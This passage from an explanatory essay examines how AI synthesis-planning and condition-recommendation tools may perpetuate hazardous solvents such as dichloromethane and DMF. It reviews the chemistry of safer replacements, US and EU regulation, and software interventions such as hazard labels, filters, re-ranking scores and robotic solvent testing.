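If chemists without a tool would copy the literature out of habit anyway, c is closer to h, and a tool that copies in proportion makes little difference. But a higher c also makes it easier for a majority tool to preserve the hazardous share. The tool is unlikely to alert anyone to the problem. According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, standard methods of estimating a model's uncertainty can't detect when missing examples make a prediction unreliable.

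### Do the results return to the training data?

The loop in premise 5 can already operate for synthesis routes inside AstraZeneca. *AiZynthFinder 4.0* (Saigiridharan, Hassen and colleagues, 2024) used in-house planning models trained on Reaxys, Pistachio and the company's own notebooks, so a chemist who follows the planner and writes up the experiment may be adding to the training data for the next version. The same could happen with solvents, since Genheden and colleagues also trained their 2022 reaction-condition models on AstraZeneca's notebooks.

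Open data can't yet create this feedback loop, because the US patent collection stops at 2016. Retraining on it also changes little. Saigiridharan and colleagues used models trained on US patents to compare the new version of their planner with the original release and its 2020 model. The old version found routes for only about 2% fewer of the 100,000 molecules.

How far the tools stray from precedent also affects which reactions end up back in the data. Saigiridharan and colleagues noticed that their planner often handled protecting groups poorly, probably because reactions that add or remove them are so common in the data. If chemists followed its suggestions, these reactions would become even more common. *Computer-Aided Retrosynthesis for Greener and Optimal Total Synthesis of a Helicase-Primase Inhibitor* found that a commercial planner tended to return only published routes, even with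 the weight on published evidence set to zero.

General-purpose AI models can be conservative too. In *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026), three professors judged the models' routes to molecules that their groups had been making but hadn't yet published. The models had no access to the literature, yet in two of the three tests they stayed with well-precedented reactions. These results concern routes, and a conventional route can still use safe solvents.

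Outside chemistry, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the whole loop with language models. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and many people try to estimate the same quantity. The people keep making their own measurements, but they also listen to the adviser, which in turn learns from them. Each person mistakes the adviser's view for independent evidence, so the group counts its own opinions again and again. The outcome depends on

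(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser. Below 1, everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, they settle on a false answer, despite an endless supply of new measurements. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that knew only what they believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions became less diverse and moved towards one extreme. The simulated people were instructed to update their views, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how strong it is among real people.

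Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between real people and ChatGPT to check whether the ideas in users' messages became less diverse after the model behind the service changed. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of the three updates they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops.

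Poor yields would soon show chemists that a tool was suggesting a useless solvent, a check that people discussing politics lack. But good yields don't show whether a solvent was necessary. Dichloromethane usually works, so a chemist who follows a suggestion to use it records a success without learning whether ethyl acetate would have worked too.

Nobody appears to have measured this loop for solvents. A large drug company could do so by recording both the solvent its tool suggested and the one the chemist used, and by withholding suggestions from a random group of chemists. It could then retrain a separate copy of the tool on each group's notebooks and compare the solvents the two copies suggest.

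### What could break the loop

Chemists can overrule the tools, and AstraZeneca's evidently do. To prevent lock-in, though, chemists would have to overrule them often, and specifically on solvents. In the model, a majority tool keeps hazardous solvents in the majority even if chemists ignore it in seven reactions out of ten.

Companies also redesign their processes before manufacturing a drug. Genheden's slides (2024) give speed as the priority for medicinal chemists, who make thousands of molecules per project in amounts from a few milligrams to 50 grams. Process chemists make from 50 grams to more than a tonne and prioritise purity, sustainability and cost. Redesign can therefore prevent much of the physical harm, but it does little to change what the tools learn, because discovery reactions far outnumber manufacturing ones in the data.

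Governments and employers can intervene whatever the software suggests. A programme like the one in *A case study in green chemistry* might cut the hazardous share of the model's record from 65% to about 33%. The majority tool would then suggest safer solvents and reinforce their use, as it had previously done for hazardous ones.

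## Why chemists keep hazardous solvents, and when they have given them up

Whether lock-in would do harm depends on premise 6, that safer solvents were available and would have worked. Dichloromethane is the best test case because chemists use it routinely and have spent years trying to replace it.

### What dichloromethane does well

Dichloromethane is very good at dissolving the kinds of molecules drug chemists handle. Sherwood (2025), in *How do you (dis)solve a problem like methylene chloride?*, attributes this to halogen bonding, a weak attraction between the solvent's chlorine atoms and electron-rich atoms in other molecules. Its low boiling point also makes it easy to evaporate afterwards, and unlike most of its replacements, it doesn't burn.

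Some reactions also go faster in dichloromethane. Almost half of the reactions chemists run in it, including amide formation, involve an attack on a carbonyl group, a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. These reactions slow down in solvents that readily accept hydrogen bonds, and dichloromethane accepts them poorly. A chemist who switches to ethyl acetate may have to wait longer or heat the mixture.

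Dichloromethane has different advantages in extraction, when the chemist shakes the finished mixture with water to wash out salts and by-products. It is denser than water, so it sinks and the chemist can drain it from the bottom of the vessel, which is especially convenient in a factory. It also absorbs about a tenth as much water as ethyl acetate, so the two layers separate more cleanly, with less risk of an emulsion, a milky mixture that can take hours to settle.

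In chromatography, a chemist washes the crude product through a column of powder, and different compounds come out at different times. Polar molecules, whose electric charge is unevenly spread, cling to the powder, and chemists generally regard a mixture of dichloromethane and methanol as the best solvent for washing them through. When a process includes chromatography, that step usually produces more waste than any other, and most of the waste is solvent.

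### Replacements and what they cost

Chromatography has some of the best-documented replacements. In 2012 Taygerly and colleagues published a chart for finding a safer mixture of similar strength to any common mixture of dichloromethane and methanol. One widely useful substitute is heptane with a 3:1 blend of ethyl acetate and ethanol. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trends in lab sustainability* that it can match the original, depending on what the chemist is separating. All the replacement mixtures on the chart contain flammable solvents, so adopting them reduces one danger but increases the risk of fire.

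Ethyl acetate can often replace dichloromethane in extraction too, though it sometimes extracts less. When researchers used it to extract organic compounds from lake sediment, they recovered somewhat less than with dichloromethane, particularly of the fatty acids. Chemists can also avoid the extraction solvent altogether by adding silicone-coated glass powder to the watery mixture. The coating soaks up the product, and the powder goes straight onto the chromatography column.

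For reactions, Sherwood searched the SciFinder database and found about 1.6 million uses of dichloromethane between 2020 and March 2025. Dependence on it varied greatly with the type of reaction:

| Reaction | Share run in dichloromethane | Other common solvents | Safer options that chemists have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an amide with the reagent HATU | 18% | DMF (74%) | Cyrene |
| Removing a Boc protecting group with acid | 44% | Dioxane (23%) | Heating in acetonitrile or water |
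| Joining an amine to an aldehyde (reductive amination) | 42% | 1,2-Dichloroethane (25%) | Ethyl acetate, dimethyl carbonate |
| Making a sulphonamide | About 67% | THF, DMF | Water |
| Splitting a tert-butyl ester with acid | 81% | All others (19%) | Water, in some cases |

A reaction that is often run in dichloromethane doesn't necessarily need it. Two-thirds of the reductive aminations used one of two chlorinated solvents, yet ethyl acetate and dimethyl carbonate both performed well on a wide range of starting materials, so the preference looks like habit. The case that dichloromethane is needed is stronger for tert-butyl esters. The successes with water include chains of sugars, which mix with water far more readily than a typical drug molecule does, so these results may not carry over to drug molecules.

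Amide formation accounts for nearly a quarter of all the dichloromethane reactions in the database. Sherwood points out that most amide couplings use another solvent, but with the coupling reagent HATU, that solvent is usually DMF, which CHEM21 also ranks as hazardous. Dichloromethane and DMF together account for about nine in ten HATU couplings. A chemist who wants to avoid both has to use a less common method, such as coupling with COMU, which works well in ethyl acetate.

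Switching to a replacement can also take time and money. Buntz reports that most replacements require chemists to adjust the whole process, which can change the yield or the mix of products. 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran often costs more per litre than dichloromethane. Cyrene mixes with water, so chemists can wash it out of the product, but this takes a lot of washing.

However, a first attempt need not take much work. Sherwood recommends trying ethyl acetate or dimethyl carbonate before redesigning anything, because these two solvents recur in so many successful replacements. At laboratory scale, that means running one or two extra flasks. The published successes probably overstate the odds, since chemists seldom publish failed replacements.

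### DMF and its relatives

The chemical case for DMF is somewhat stronger. It dissolves both salts and most organic molecules, and it speeds up substitution reactions, in which an electron-rich reagent displaces part of another molecule. Water and alcohols slow such a reagent by forming hydrogen bonds with it, whereas DMF leaves it free to react. *Replacement of Less-Preferred Dipolar Aprotic and Ethereal Solvents in Synthetic Organic Chemistry*, a review that Sneddon co-wrote, attributes nearly half of the use of DMF and similar solvents, excluding acetonitrile, to these reactions.

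DMF is also cheap, at about £10 a litre in bulk, but it can harm an unborn child and is hard to remove. Its high boiling point makes it expensive to recover by distillation, so chemists often wash it out with water and then have to dispose of the contaminated water, sometimes by burning it.

Discovery laboratories could avoid DMF more often than they do. In papers from 2020, process chemists used acetonitrile more than DMF, while medicinal chemists did the reverse. The review suggests that process chemists assess risks more thoroughly before they scale up a reaction. They also run a different mix of reactions, so the comparison doesn't show how often acetonitrile would have worked in the medicinal chemists' reactions. In one difficult kind of amide coupling, between a crowded acid and an unreactive amine, acetonitrile gave better results than DMF.

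### Precedent, speed and teaching

The same review lists the abundance of published recipes among the main reasons for DMF's popularity, next to its dissolving power and its price.

Chemists also reuse reactions. Bartosz Grzybowski, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, and colleagues analysed millions of them. According to Chemistry World's account of the work, chemists report a couple of million reactions a year but discover perhaps a couple of thousand new types. Only a few hundred to a thousand types have ever become popular, and those tend to be reliable and cheap and to work on many different molecules. Reusing a reaction doesn't require reusing its solvent, but a chemist who copies a recipe usually copies the solvent too.

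Speed matters most in early drug discovery. A chemist who needs a few milligrams of a new molecule for a biological test might use 5 millilitres of dichloromethane. Finding a safer solvent could take a day and would save only those 5 millilitres, on a molecule that the company will probably abandon. The same day's work is worthwhile for a process chemist planning a 1,000-litre batch. The discovery chemist's choice can therefore be a habit without being careless.

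Sherwood wants the change to begin in teaching laboratories, reasonably assuming that chemists keep using the solvents they trained with. Nobody seems to have measured how strong that effect is. Students can learn basic techniques without hazardous solvents. Those who made paracetamol used water for the reaction and ethyl acetate for the extraction.

The law sometimes keeps an old solvent in use. Food regulations in the United States and the European Union list the solvents that manufacturers may use. Both allow dichloromethane for decaffeinating coffee, provided that the coffee retains no more than 10 parts per million in the United States or 2 in the EU. Manufacturers can't use a new, safer solvent until legislators add it to the lists.

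### A department that halved its use

*A case study in green chemistry* gives the clearest evidence that chemists can change their habits. It describes a department of about 300 chemists that halved its use of seven hazardous solvents in two years. The department set this goal itself, as part of its commitment to the 12 principles of green chemistry, one of which concerns solvents. It took practical steps and deliberately tried to change its chemists' mindsets.

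If the chemists had needed all of that solvent, they could not have halved their use so quickly without giving up much of their research. Some of the remaining half may have been necessary, and some may have reflected the habits that were hardest to break. The total could also have fallen because chemists used smaller volumes, and the average may combine one solvent that nearly disappeared with another that hardly changed. The department had no comparison group, so a change in its projects could account for part of the drop.

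Sherwood credits the pharmaceutical industry with impressive reductions in its use of dichloromethane, and infers that regulation isn't always necessary. But the reductions haven't spread to research chemistry as a whole. In the journals Sherwood surveyed, dichloromethane was as popular in 2023 as in 2020.

### The US rule on methylene chloride

American regulators have restricted dichloromethane, or methylene chloride, mainly to protect workers. Its vapour can kill quickly. Between 1980 and 2018 it killed 85 people in the United States, 74 of them at work, and many of the victims were stripping paint in enclosed spaces.

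The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the legal exposure limit twentyfold in *Occupational Exposure to Methylene Chloride* (1997). In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much lower limits under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act.

| Limit, in parts per million of air | Eight-hour average | 15-minute average |
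|---|---|---|
| OSHA, until 1997 | 500 | None (absolute ceiling of 1,000) |
| OSHA, since 1997 | 25 | 125 |
| EPA's 2024 rule | 2 | 16 |

Besides setting exposure limits, EPA's rule divided the uses of dichloromethane into 53 categories and banned 40 of them, including all consumer uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The other 13, including laboratory research and teaching, could continue if employers measured the vapour in the air, kept it below the new limits, and provided training and protective equipment. The rule did not apply to drug manufacture, which accounts for about a third of dichloromethane use, or to food processing, because other laws cover them.

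Many laboratories struggled with the new limit of two parts per million. That is about 7 milligrams per cubic metre, barely above the 6 milligrams that EPA had found to be typical in laboratories. The University of Alabama warned its researchers that a fume hood would not guarantee compliance, and cited a measurement of 110 parts per million where someone was washing glassware in a sink. The university required research leaders to justify any continued use with evidence, whereas usually a chemist has to justify changing solvents by showing that the new one works.

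Laboratories also asked for more time. Many told EPA that they used small amounts of methylene chloride occasionally, but might have to check hundreds of rooms. In November 2025 the agency gave non-federal laboratories another 18 months. SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Delays Methylene Chloride Regulations Compliance Date for Laboratories* (2025) lists the new deadlines: 9 November 2026 for the first air measurements, 8 February 2027 for meeting the exposure limit, and 10 May 2027 for a written control plan.

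Those deadlines no longer apply, and neither do the bans on consumer and commercial uses. On 15 September 2026 the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule and the finding of risk behind it, and returned both to EPA, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). OSHA's limits of 25 and 125 parts per million remain.

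The court objected to how EPA had reached its decision, but did not find that dichloromethane is safe. EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the law requires a separate judgement for each use. The court also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. In May 2025, EPA had already told the court that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). EPA can try again with a better-supported rule, but Liz Hitchcock of the campaign group Toxic-Free Future notes that the one it lost had taken 12 years (Hitchcock (2026), in *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*).

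The rule seems to have changed behaviour before it fell. In January 2026 Buntz reported that laboratories were moving away from dichloromethane ahead of the deadlines, and that many safety teams were treating the rule as a gradual phase-out. Those laboratories were responding to a limit that many of them could not easily meet with their existing equipment. OSHA's much larger cut in 1997 had no visible effect on York's flat trend, perhaps because a fume hood usually keeps a chemist well below 25 parts per million. An exposure limit probably changes the choice of solvent only when ventilation isn't enough to meet it.

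### European restrictions

The EU has restricted DMF since 12 December 2023, but has not banned it. Suppliers may sell it, or mixtures containing at least 0.3% of it, only if their safety documents limit workers' exposure to 6 milligrams per cubic metre of air and to 1.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day through the skin. A laboratory that stays below these limits can keep using DMF. A similar restriction on NMP, a solvent of the same family, has applied since May 2020.

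The EU regulates 1,2-dichloroethane more strictly. A company needs a permit to use it on an industrial scale, and each permit expires after 4 to 12 years. Regulators keep the permits short to push industry to find alternatives. For dichloromethane, the EU has concentrated on paint strippers, and in 2012 it banned those containing the solvent.

### When the replacement is also harmful

A regrettable substitution replaces one harmful chemical with another that turns out to be harmful too. Dichloromethane is a mild example. Early solvent guides treated it as safer than chloroform or 1,2-dichloroethane. This was correct, because chloroform does more damage to organs with repeated exposure and the evidence that 1,2-dichloroethane causes cancer is stronger. But chemists who followed the advice came to depend on a solvent that also damages the ozone layer and that regulators later tried to restrict.

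Replacing DMF with NMP would be a clearer mistake. The two have similar dissolving power, but both can harm an unborn child, as can dimethylacetamide. A company that switched from NMP to DMF when the EU restricted NMP in 2020 would have faced a restriction on DMF less than four years later.

Sherwood's figures show how easily this could happen with dichloromethane. After dichloromethane, the most popular solvent for removing a Boc group is dioxane, which causes cancer. For reductive amination it is 1,2-dichloroethane, and for amide coupling with HATU it is DMF. A company policy or software that forbids only dichloromethane may therefore lead chemists to use another hazardous solvent.

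### Habit or need?

Chemists probably use dichloromethane mostly out of habit in amide coupling, reductive amination and routine chromatography, where they have tested safer options on many different molecules. They more often need it for splitting tert-butyl esters, for large-scale extraction, and for starting materials that won't dissolve in anything milder. DMF is somewhere in between, because it speeds up substitution reactions for a sound chemical reason, but chemists also use it for many other purposes.

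No study gives an overall percentage for how much hazardous solvent use could be avoided. Judging by the department that halved its use, a typical discovery laboratory could avoid roughly half of its hazardous solvents within a few years using existing methods. This is a rough guess based on one motivated organisation. The figure could be higher where chemists have more time to experiment, or lower where they work with unusually insoluble molecules.

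Premise 6 is therefore true of many reactions but not all. It is also more convincing about the future than about the past. Ethyl acetate was available throughout the period that York studied, but much of the evidence that it and other safer solvents work is recent. The chromatography chart dates from 2012, and the tests of Cyrene in amide coupling date from 2018, two years after the US patent collection ends. A chemist who chose dichloromethane in 1985 could not have looked up these results, but the developers of a tool that suggests it today could have included them.

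## Ways to make the tools suggest safer solvents

In its release on the patent study, the University of York predicts what the tools will do "without deliberate intervention". That could cover anything from a warning label to a year of experiments. In this section, "deliberate intervention" means any change to a synthesis-planning tool, or to the data behind it, that makes chemists less likely to use a hazardous solvent than if the tool followed how often each solvent was used in the past.

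Testing whether an intervention had worked would require measuring both the share of reactions that chemists run in hazardous solvents afterwards and the share of their reactions that succeed. A tool that always suggested water would score perfectly on the first measure, even though few of the reactions would succeed.

### Labelling the hazard

The easiest change is to keep the tools' suggestions as they are and show how hazardous each solvent is. AI4Green, the laboratory notebook software that Boobier and colleagues built at the University of Nottingham, does this for solvents that chemists pick themselves. When a chemist enters a solvent for her reaction, the software colours it according to its CHEM21 tier. She can then open a flashcard with the solvent's scores for safety, health and environment, and compare it side by side with another solvent's card. Some cards also list a substitute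 from an industrial replacement guide, with the reason for it.

The separate scores improve on a tier alone because they distinguish a fire risk such as diethyl ether from a carcinogen such as benzene.

A condition recommender could do the same with a table that matches each solvent to its tier, without changing the model. ASKCOS is open-source, so anyone who runs a copy could add a coloured column to its list of proposed conditions.

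A label helps only if the chemist acts on it. Boobier and colleagues describe how the colours work but don't report whether anyone chose a different solvent because of them. If most of a tool's suggestions are red, chemists may soon stop noticing the colour. The proposed substitutes are also matched to the solvent rather than the reaction, so the chemist still has to work out whether one suits her reaction. In the earlier model, it is a lot to expect labels to bring uptake of the majority tool from 50% to below the lock-in threshold, because chemists would have to reject about four in ten of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted.

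Labels in a notebook also reach only the people who use it. In 2023 AI4Green's users were several academic groups, mainly at Nottingham. Boobier and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 7% of respondents used an electronic notebook in their daily laboratory work, though that figure is old.

The notebook may be more valuable for the reaction results it records. After running a reaction, the chemist can enter how much product she got and how much starting material was left, and the software calculates the yield and conversion. A reaction that failed in ethyl acetate can therefore stay on file with its solvent and poor yield, which is information that patents lack. Boobier and colleagues want to use such records to suggest less hazardous solvents. They expect privacy to be a problem and plan to let users decide how much of their data to share.

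### Filtering out listed solvents

A filter stops the tool from suggesting any solvent on a list, but the solvents it suggests instead may not be much safer.

In the invented set of 60 reactions in dichloromethane, 25 in THF and 15 in ethyl acetate, a filter on CHEM21's hazardous tiers removes dichloromethane. THF then accounts for 25 of the remaining 40 records, so the tool suggests THF, which carries the same cancer warning as dichloromethane. The developer would have to filter out the problematic tier as well for the tool to suggest ethyl acetate, but that would also remove Cyrene, one of the better replacements for DMF.

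The same problem arises with real reactions. For amide couplings with the reagent HATU, filtering out reactions that use dichloromethane or DMF would leave the tool with fewer than one in ten of the recorded examples.

The timing of the filter also matters. If the developer deletes QUARC's hazardous suggestions at the end, the chemist may get an empty list. If the developer instead blocks those solvents while QUARC is assembling its suggestions, the model uses the next most probable solvent. The chemist then always gets an answer, even when no permitted solvent suits the reaction, and nothing on the screen distinguishes that answer from a good one.

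Chemists who plan routes with ASKCOS can already ban a molecule or a reaction from their future search results, as Tu and colleagues describe. A similar filter for solvents would suit a laboratory that has decided to stop buying a particular solvent. Such filters are easiest to defend for the highly hazardous tier, since the CHEM21 guide already advises keeping those solvents out of the laboratory.

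### Re-ranking by hazard

Re-ranking keeps every solvent on the list but moves the hazardous ones down. ASKCOS does something similar with ingredients. After its models propose them for a step, a quick check removes the implausible ones, and the program reorders the rest by complexity and whether they are for sale. So its developers have already accepted that the most probable answer isn't always the most useful one, and hazard would be another criterion for reordering the list.

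A simple formula for solvents is

score = ln(p) − k × tier

where p is the probability that the model gives to a solvent. The tier is 0 for recommended, 1 for problematic and 2 for hazardous, and k is a number that the developer chooses. A larger k gives hazard more weight against frequency. For the 60/25/15 split, the scores are:

| k | Dichloromethane | THF | Ethyl acetate | First suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
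| 0 | −0.51 | −1.39 | −1.90 | Dichloromethane |
| 0.6 | −1.71 | −1.99 | −1.90 | Dichloromethane |
| 0.8 | −2.11 | −2.19 | −1.90 | Ethyl acetate |
| 1.0 | −2.51 | −2.39 | −1.90 | Ethyl acetate |

Ethyl acetate overtakes dichloromethane when ln(0.15) > ln(0.60) − 2k. This rearranges to 2k > ln(0.60/0.15) = ln(4) ≈ 1.39, so k must exceed about 0.69.

Subtracting k from the log-probability for each tier divides the probability by a fixed factor, which is 2 at k = 0.69. Dichloromethane is two tiers down, so its probability halves twice, from 60% to 15%, level with ethyl acetate. THF never ranks first, because it overtakes dichloromethane only at a k of about 0.88, when ethyl acetate is already ahead of both. Re-ranking therefore avoids the filter's mistake of promoting THF.

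With k at 0.8, a recommended solvent beats a hazardous one if chemists have used it at least a fifth as often. Chemists use dichloromethane for 81% of the reactions that split tert-butyl esters with acid, so a recommended solvent with a 10% share would not displace it. That is probably the right result, because the case for needing dichloromethane in this reaction is fairly good. But the formula would give the same result if chemists used dichloromethane purely out of habit.

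Re-ranking also cannot help with a solvent that was missing from the model's training data, such as the rare ones that QUARC leaves out. That solvent has a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so no value of k will move it up the list.

The formula treats the step from recommended to problematic as equal to the step from problematic to hazardous, but CHEM21's tiers are categories that don't measure the amount of harm. A developer could use the guide's underlying scores instead, but would then have to decide how to weigh fire risk against cancer risk.

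The score's most serious limitation is that it doesn't show whether the reaction works in ethyl acetate. The 15% is only how often chemists chose that solvent, so someone still has to predict the outcome in each solvent or run the reaction.

If a separate model could estimate the chance of success, s, in each solvent, the developer could add ln(s) to the solvent's score. With k = 0.8 and a 95% chance of success, dichloromethane scores −2.16. Ethyl acetate stays just ahead at −2.12 if its chance is 80%, but at 30% it scores −3.10 and falls behind. The tool would then recommend the hazardous solvent because the reaction is more likely to work in it, rather than because chemists used it more often in the past. The University of York's guide to 365 solvents similarly predicts conversion for some reactions.

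Solvent suggestions from general-purpose language models are harder to re-rank because many of these models give a written answer with no list of probabilities. The nearest equivalent is to give the model a standing instruction to prefer recommended solvents, then automatically check its answer against a solvent guide.

### Changing what the model learns

Developers can also intervene earlier by changing the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. If each ethyl acetate record in the invented set counts four times, the data contains the equivalent of 60 reactions in dichloromethane, 60 in ethyl acetate and 25 in THF, and the model learns to treat the first two solvents as equally likely.

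The same factor of four separated the two solvents in the re-ranking example, because reweighting and re-ranking can be equivalent. If the developer gives recommended solvents full weight, problematic ones half and hazardous ones a quarter, a model that learned these weighted frequencies perfectly would rank the solvents exactly as the formula does with k = 0.69. Reweighting therefore builds the same preference into the model, where it is harder to see, and adds no knowledge about which solvents work.

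Reweighting is also harder to adjust, because new weights require retraining, whereas an employer can change k in a moment. It can also have side effects, because each record contains more than a solvent. If chemists tended to heat their reactions in ethyl acetate, extra weight on those records could raise the temperatures the model predicts for other reactions too. If a new solvent appears in only ten records, a weight large enough to matter would mostly train the model to repeat those ten recipes.

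Adding records is different because it can supply new knowledge. To bring ethyl acetate level with dichloromethane in the invented set, someone would have to add 45 successful reactions in ethyl acetate for every 100 existing records. For a popular type of reaction with 100,000 records, that is 45,000 experiments, and more if some fail. The developer would need far fewer if they chose experiments for what they reveal, for example by testing the same molecule in several solvents. The aim would then be to train the model to predict when ethyl acetate works, not just to outnumber the old records.

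### Routes that avoid hazardous solvents

A route search can account for hazard by giving every step penalty points and ranking the route with the lowest total first. Suppose each step adds 1 point, and a hazardous solvent adds another 0.5. A three-step route with dichloromethane in every step totals 4.5, while a four-step route in ethyl acetate totals 4, so the search ranks the longer route first.

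That preference may be a mistake, because the fourth step needs solvent for its own reaction and purification. A sensible penalty would therefore include an estimate of the amount of solvent used.

The method also depends on what the condition recommender suggests. In *From Feasible to Practical*, for example, the toxicity penalties applied to whatever QUARC suggested for each step. If QUARC suggests dichloromethane for a step that would work equally well in ethyl acetate, the penalty counts against the route, even though the problem is the suggested solvent. The search could then reject a short, good route that needed only a change of solvent. It makes sense to correct the recommender, or at least to consider several solvents for each step, before using its suggestions to choose between routes.

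A planner can find its routes as usual and then sort them by hazard, which is simple but can't recover a route that the search never found. Penalizing hazard during the search could find better routes, but the program would have to predict conditions for many steps that it later discards. For a molecule such as cenobamate, for which ASKCOS returned 200 routes, sorting afterwards may be enough.

Unlike the other software changes, a hazard-aware route search may help when a reaction needs dichloromethane. No change to the recommender will make that reaction safer, but a planner may be able to find a different one. For example, a chemist who doesn't want to split a tert-butyl ester with acid could choose another protecting group several steps earlier.

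### Testing safer solvents by machine

Only experiments can show that a safer solvent works, and machines have made experiments much cheaper. Chemists can also avoid testing every combination by using Bayesian optimisation. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to estimate how well each untried set of conditions will work and how uncertain that estimate is. The program picks an experiment that looks promising or would be informative, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

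This can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. *Heuristic Data-Driven Evolution of Synergistic Cobalt (IV)-Enamine Catalysis* (2025) reports a search that found good conditions for a new cobalt-catalysed reaction within 63 experiments, from more than a million possible sets of conditions.

Solvents are harder to optimise than temperatures because no continuous scale connects dichloromethane to ethyl acetate. *Autonomous Optimization of Discrete Reaction Parameters* (2025) describes a system that optimises solvent choice. A robot ran Suzuki couplings on a molecule with two reactive sites, and the goal was to make only one react. The program varied the solvent, the base and the ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst and changes how it behaves), while an instrument connected to the robot analysed the products.

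These searches are designed to make a reaction work better, so they choose a safer solvent only by luck, but adding hazard to the goal is easy. Suppose a reaction gives an 85% yield in dichloromethane and 78% in ethyl acetate. A program that maximises yield picks dichloromethane. If the developer subtracts five points for each CHEM21 tier below "recommended", dichloromethane's score drops to 75 and the program picks ethyl acetate. Alternatively, the developer can give the robot only recommended solvents and allow others if none of those works. This method is easier to explain to chemists, who don't have to decide how many points of yield a tier is worth.

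The 31-day project by Google DeepMind and Molecule.one shows how quickly such work can now be done. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives few details, but a Ukrainian news report, *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), describes the steps. On 2 October the companies connected DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry platform, and asked for new ideas. Human chemists gave some guidance, such as to run all the steps in one vessel to reduce costs. Within three days the AI had a plan to join two common building blocks through a carbon–carbon bond by deleting a nitrogen atom.

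Maria designed 384 experiments in half an hour, and the chemists adjusted them before the robots ran them. Almost all of them failed. Human chemists traced the problem to two incompatible ingredients present in nearly every experiment. One experiment without one of these ingredients had worked, and in the next round 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last runs, six of seven experiments gave the desired product.

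Neither Сизов nor Molecule.one's announcement mentions solvents, so it's unclear from them whether the AI or the chemists considered solvent hazard. The instruction to use one vessel may have reduced solvent use, since the chemist doesn't have to isolate and purify a product halfway through. But Сизов gives cost as the reason for the instruction, and a one-vessel process can still use a hazardous solvent.

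The project is relevant to solvents mainly because of its failed reactions. A patent on the new process would probably describe the reactions that worked and leave out most of the first 384, even though the failures revealed the incompatibility, which neither the chemists nor the AI had predicted. A solvent recommender needs the same kind of evidence. Data showing that a reaction failed in ethyl acetate but worked in dichloromethane provide a chemical reason to suggest dichloromethane. If the reaction worked in both, the tool can suggest ethyl acetate with some confidence.

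Laboratories can now collect that evidence on a large scale. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that the company was running 12,000 tiny reactions a week and had run more than 200,000 in a year. A 384-well plate could test 48 pairs of ingredients in eight solvents each, so 12,000 reactions a week would cover 1,500 pairs. Old patents rarely contain even one direct comparison of solvents, but a laboratory working at that rate could make about 6,000 a month.

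Such tests have limits. Volatile solvents evaporate quickly from a few microlitres of liquid, so a result may not hold in a flask. Testing the reaction alone also doesn't show whether the product will separate cleanly from water afterwards. And somebody has to decide to spend the robots' time on old, reliable reactions, which is less exciting than discovering a new one. Molecule.one has done related work, though. In June 2026 it announced that its AI had improved a difficult reaction that medicinal chemists already used.

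Companies may also keep the results to themselves. A drug company could use them to improve its own tool, but the open recommenders would go on learning from patents.

### Who should choose the default?

Once a tool can rank solvents by hazard, its developers have to decide whether the safer solvent should come first. Boobier and colleagues leave the choice of solvent to the chemist, and want AI4Green's flashcards to "empower the user" to choose a better one at the planning stage. Re-ranking the suggestions to put safer solvents first goes further, because even a chemist who doesn't think about the solvent will end up with a safer one.

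The case for steering chemists toward safer solvents is that any list already steers them toward whatever it puts first. When a tool puts dichloromethane first because it is popular, nobody has chosen that default for a good reason. Steering also suits busy discovery chemists, who may well accept an alternative solvent if the tool has already found it.

However, a fixed penalty for each tier ignores exposure, as the tiers themselves mostly do. Dichloromethane in a good fume hood may be less dangerous than a flammable replacement next to a hot plate, and the chemist knows which situation she is in. Most users will also assume that the first suggestion is the one most likely to work, so a developer who re-ranks the list without telling them exploits their trust.

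Failed reactions also waste solvent and starting materials. Suppose a chemist runs 100 reactions, each in 5 millilitres of solvent, and tries ethyl acetate before dichloromethane every time. Ethyl acetate works in 70 of them, and she repeats the other 30 in dichloromethane. Her use of dichloromethane falls from 500 millilitres to 150, but her total solvent use rises from 500 to 650, and she has done 30 reactions twice. This is worthwhile if the starting materials are cheap. But if each took ten steps to make, replacing what she lost could easily use more hazardous solvent than she saved.

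The answer therefore depends on how often the safer solvent works, which varies by reaction. For reductive amination, a tool can reasonably rank ethyl acetate or dimethyl carbonate first. For splitting tert-butyl esters, it would be better to keep dichloromethane first and label it as hazardous. Using one value of k for all reactions would produce the wrong ranking for one of these two.

The tool can address most of the objection about trust by showing the most common solvent and the safest one supported by evidence side by side, each honestly labelled. One would still have to be preselected, particularly for a robot that runs the first option, and the safer one is the better choice wherever tests support it. A company could check this by randomly assigning half its chemists the safer default and the other half only the labels, then comparing the two groups' solvent choices and failure rates.

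Chemists should be able to override the default in seconds, but the tool could prompt them for a reason, such as "starting material won't dissolve" or "we always use it." A few thousand answers would help developers tell when chemists need a solvent and when they use it out of habit, which developers can't tell from more than a million patented reactions.
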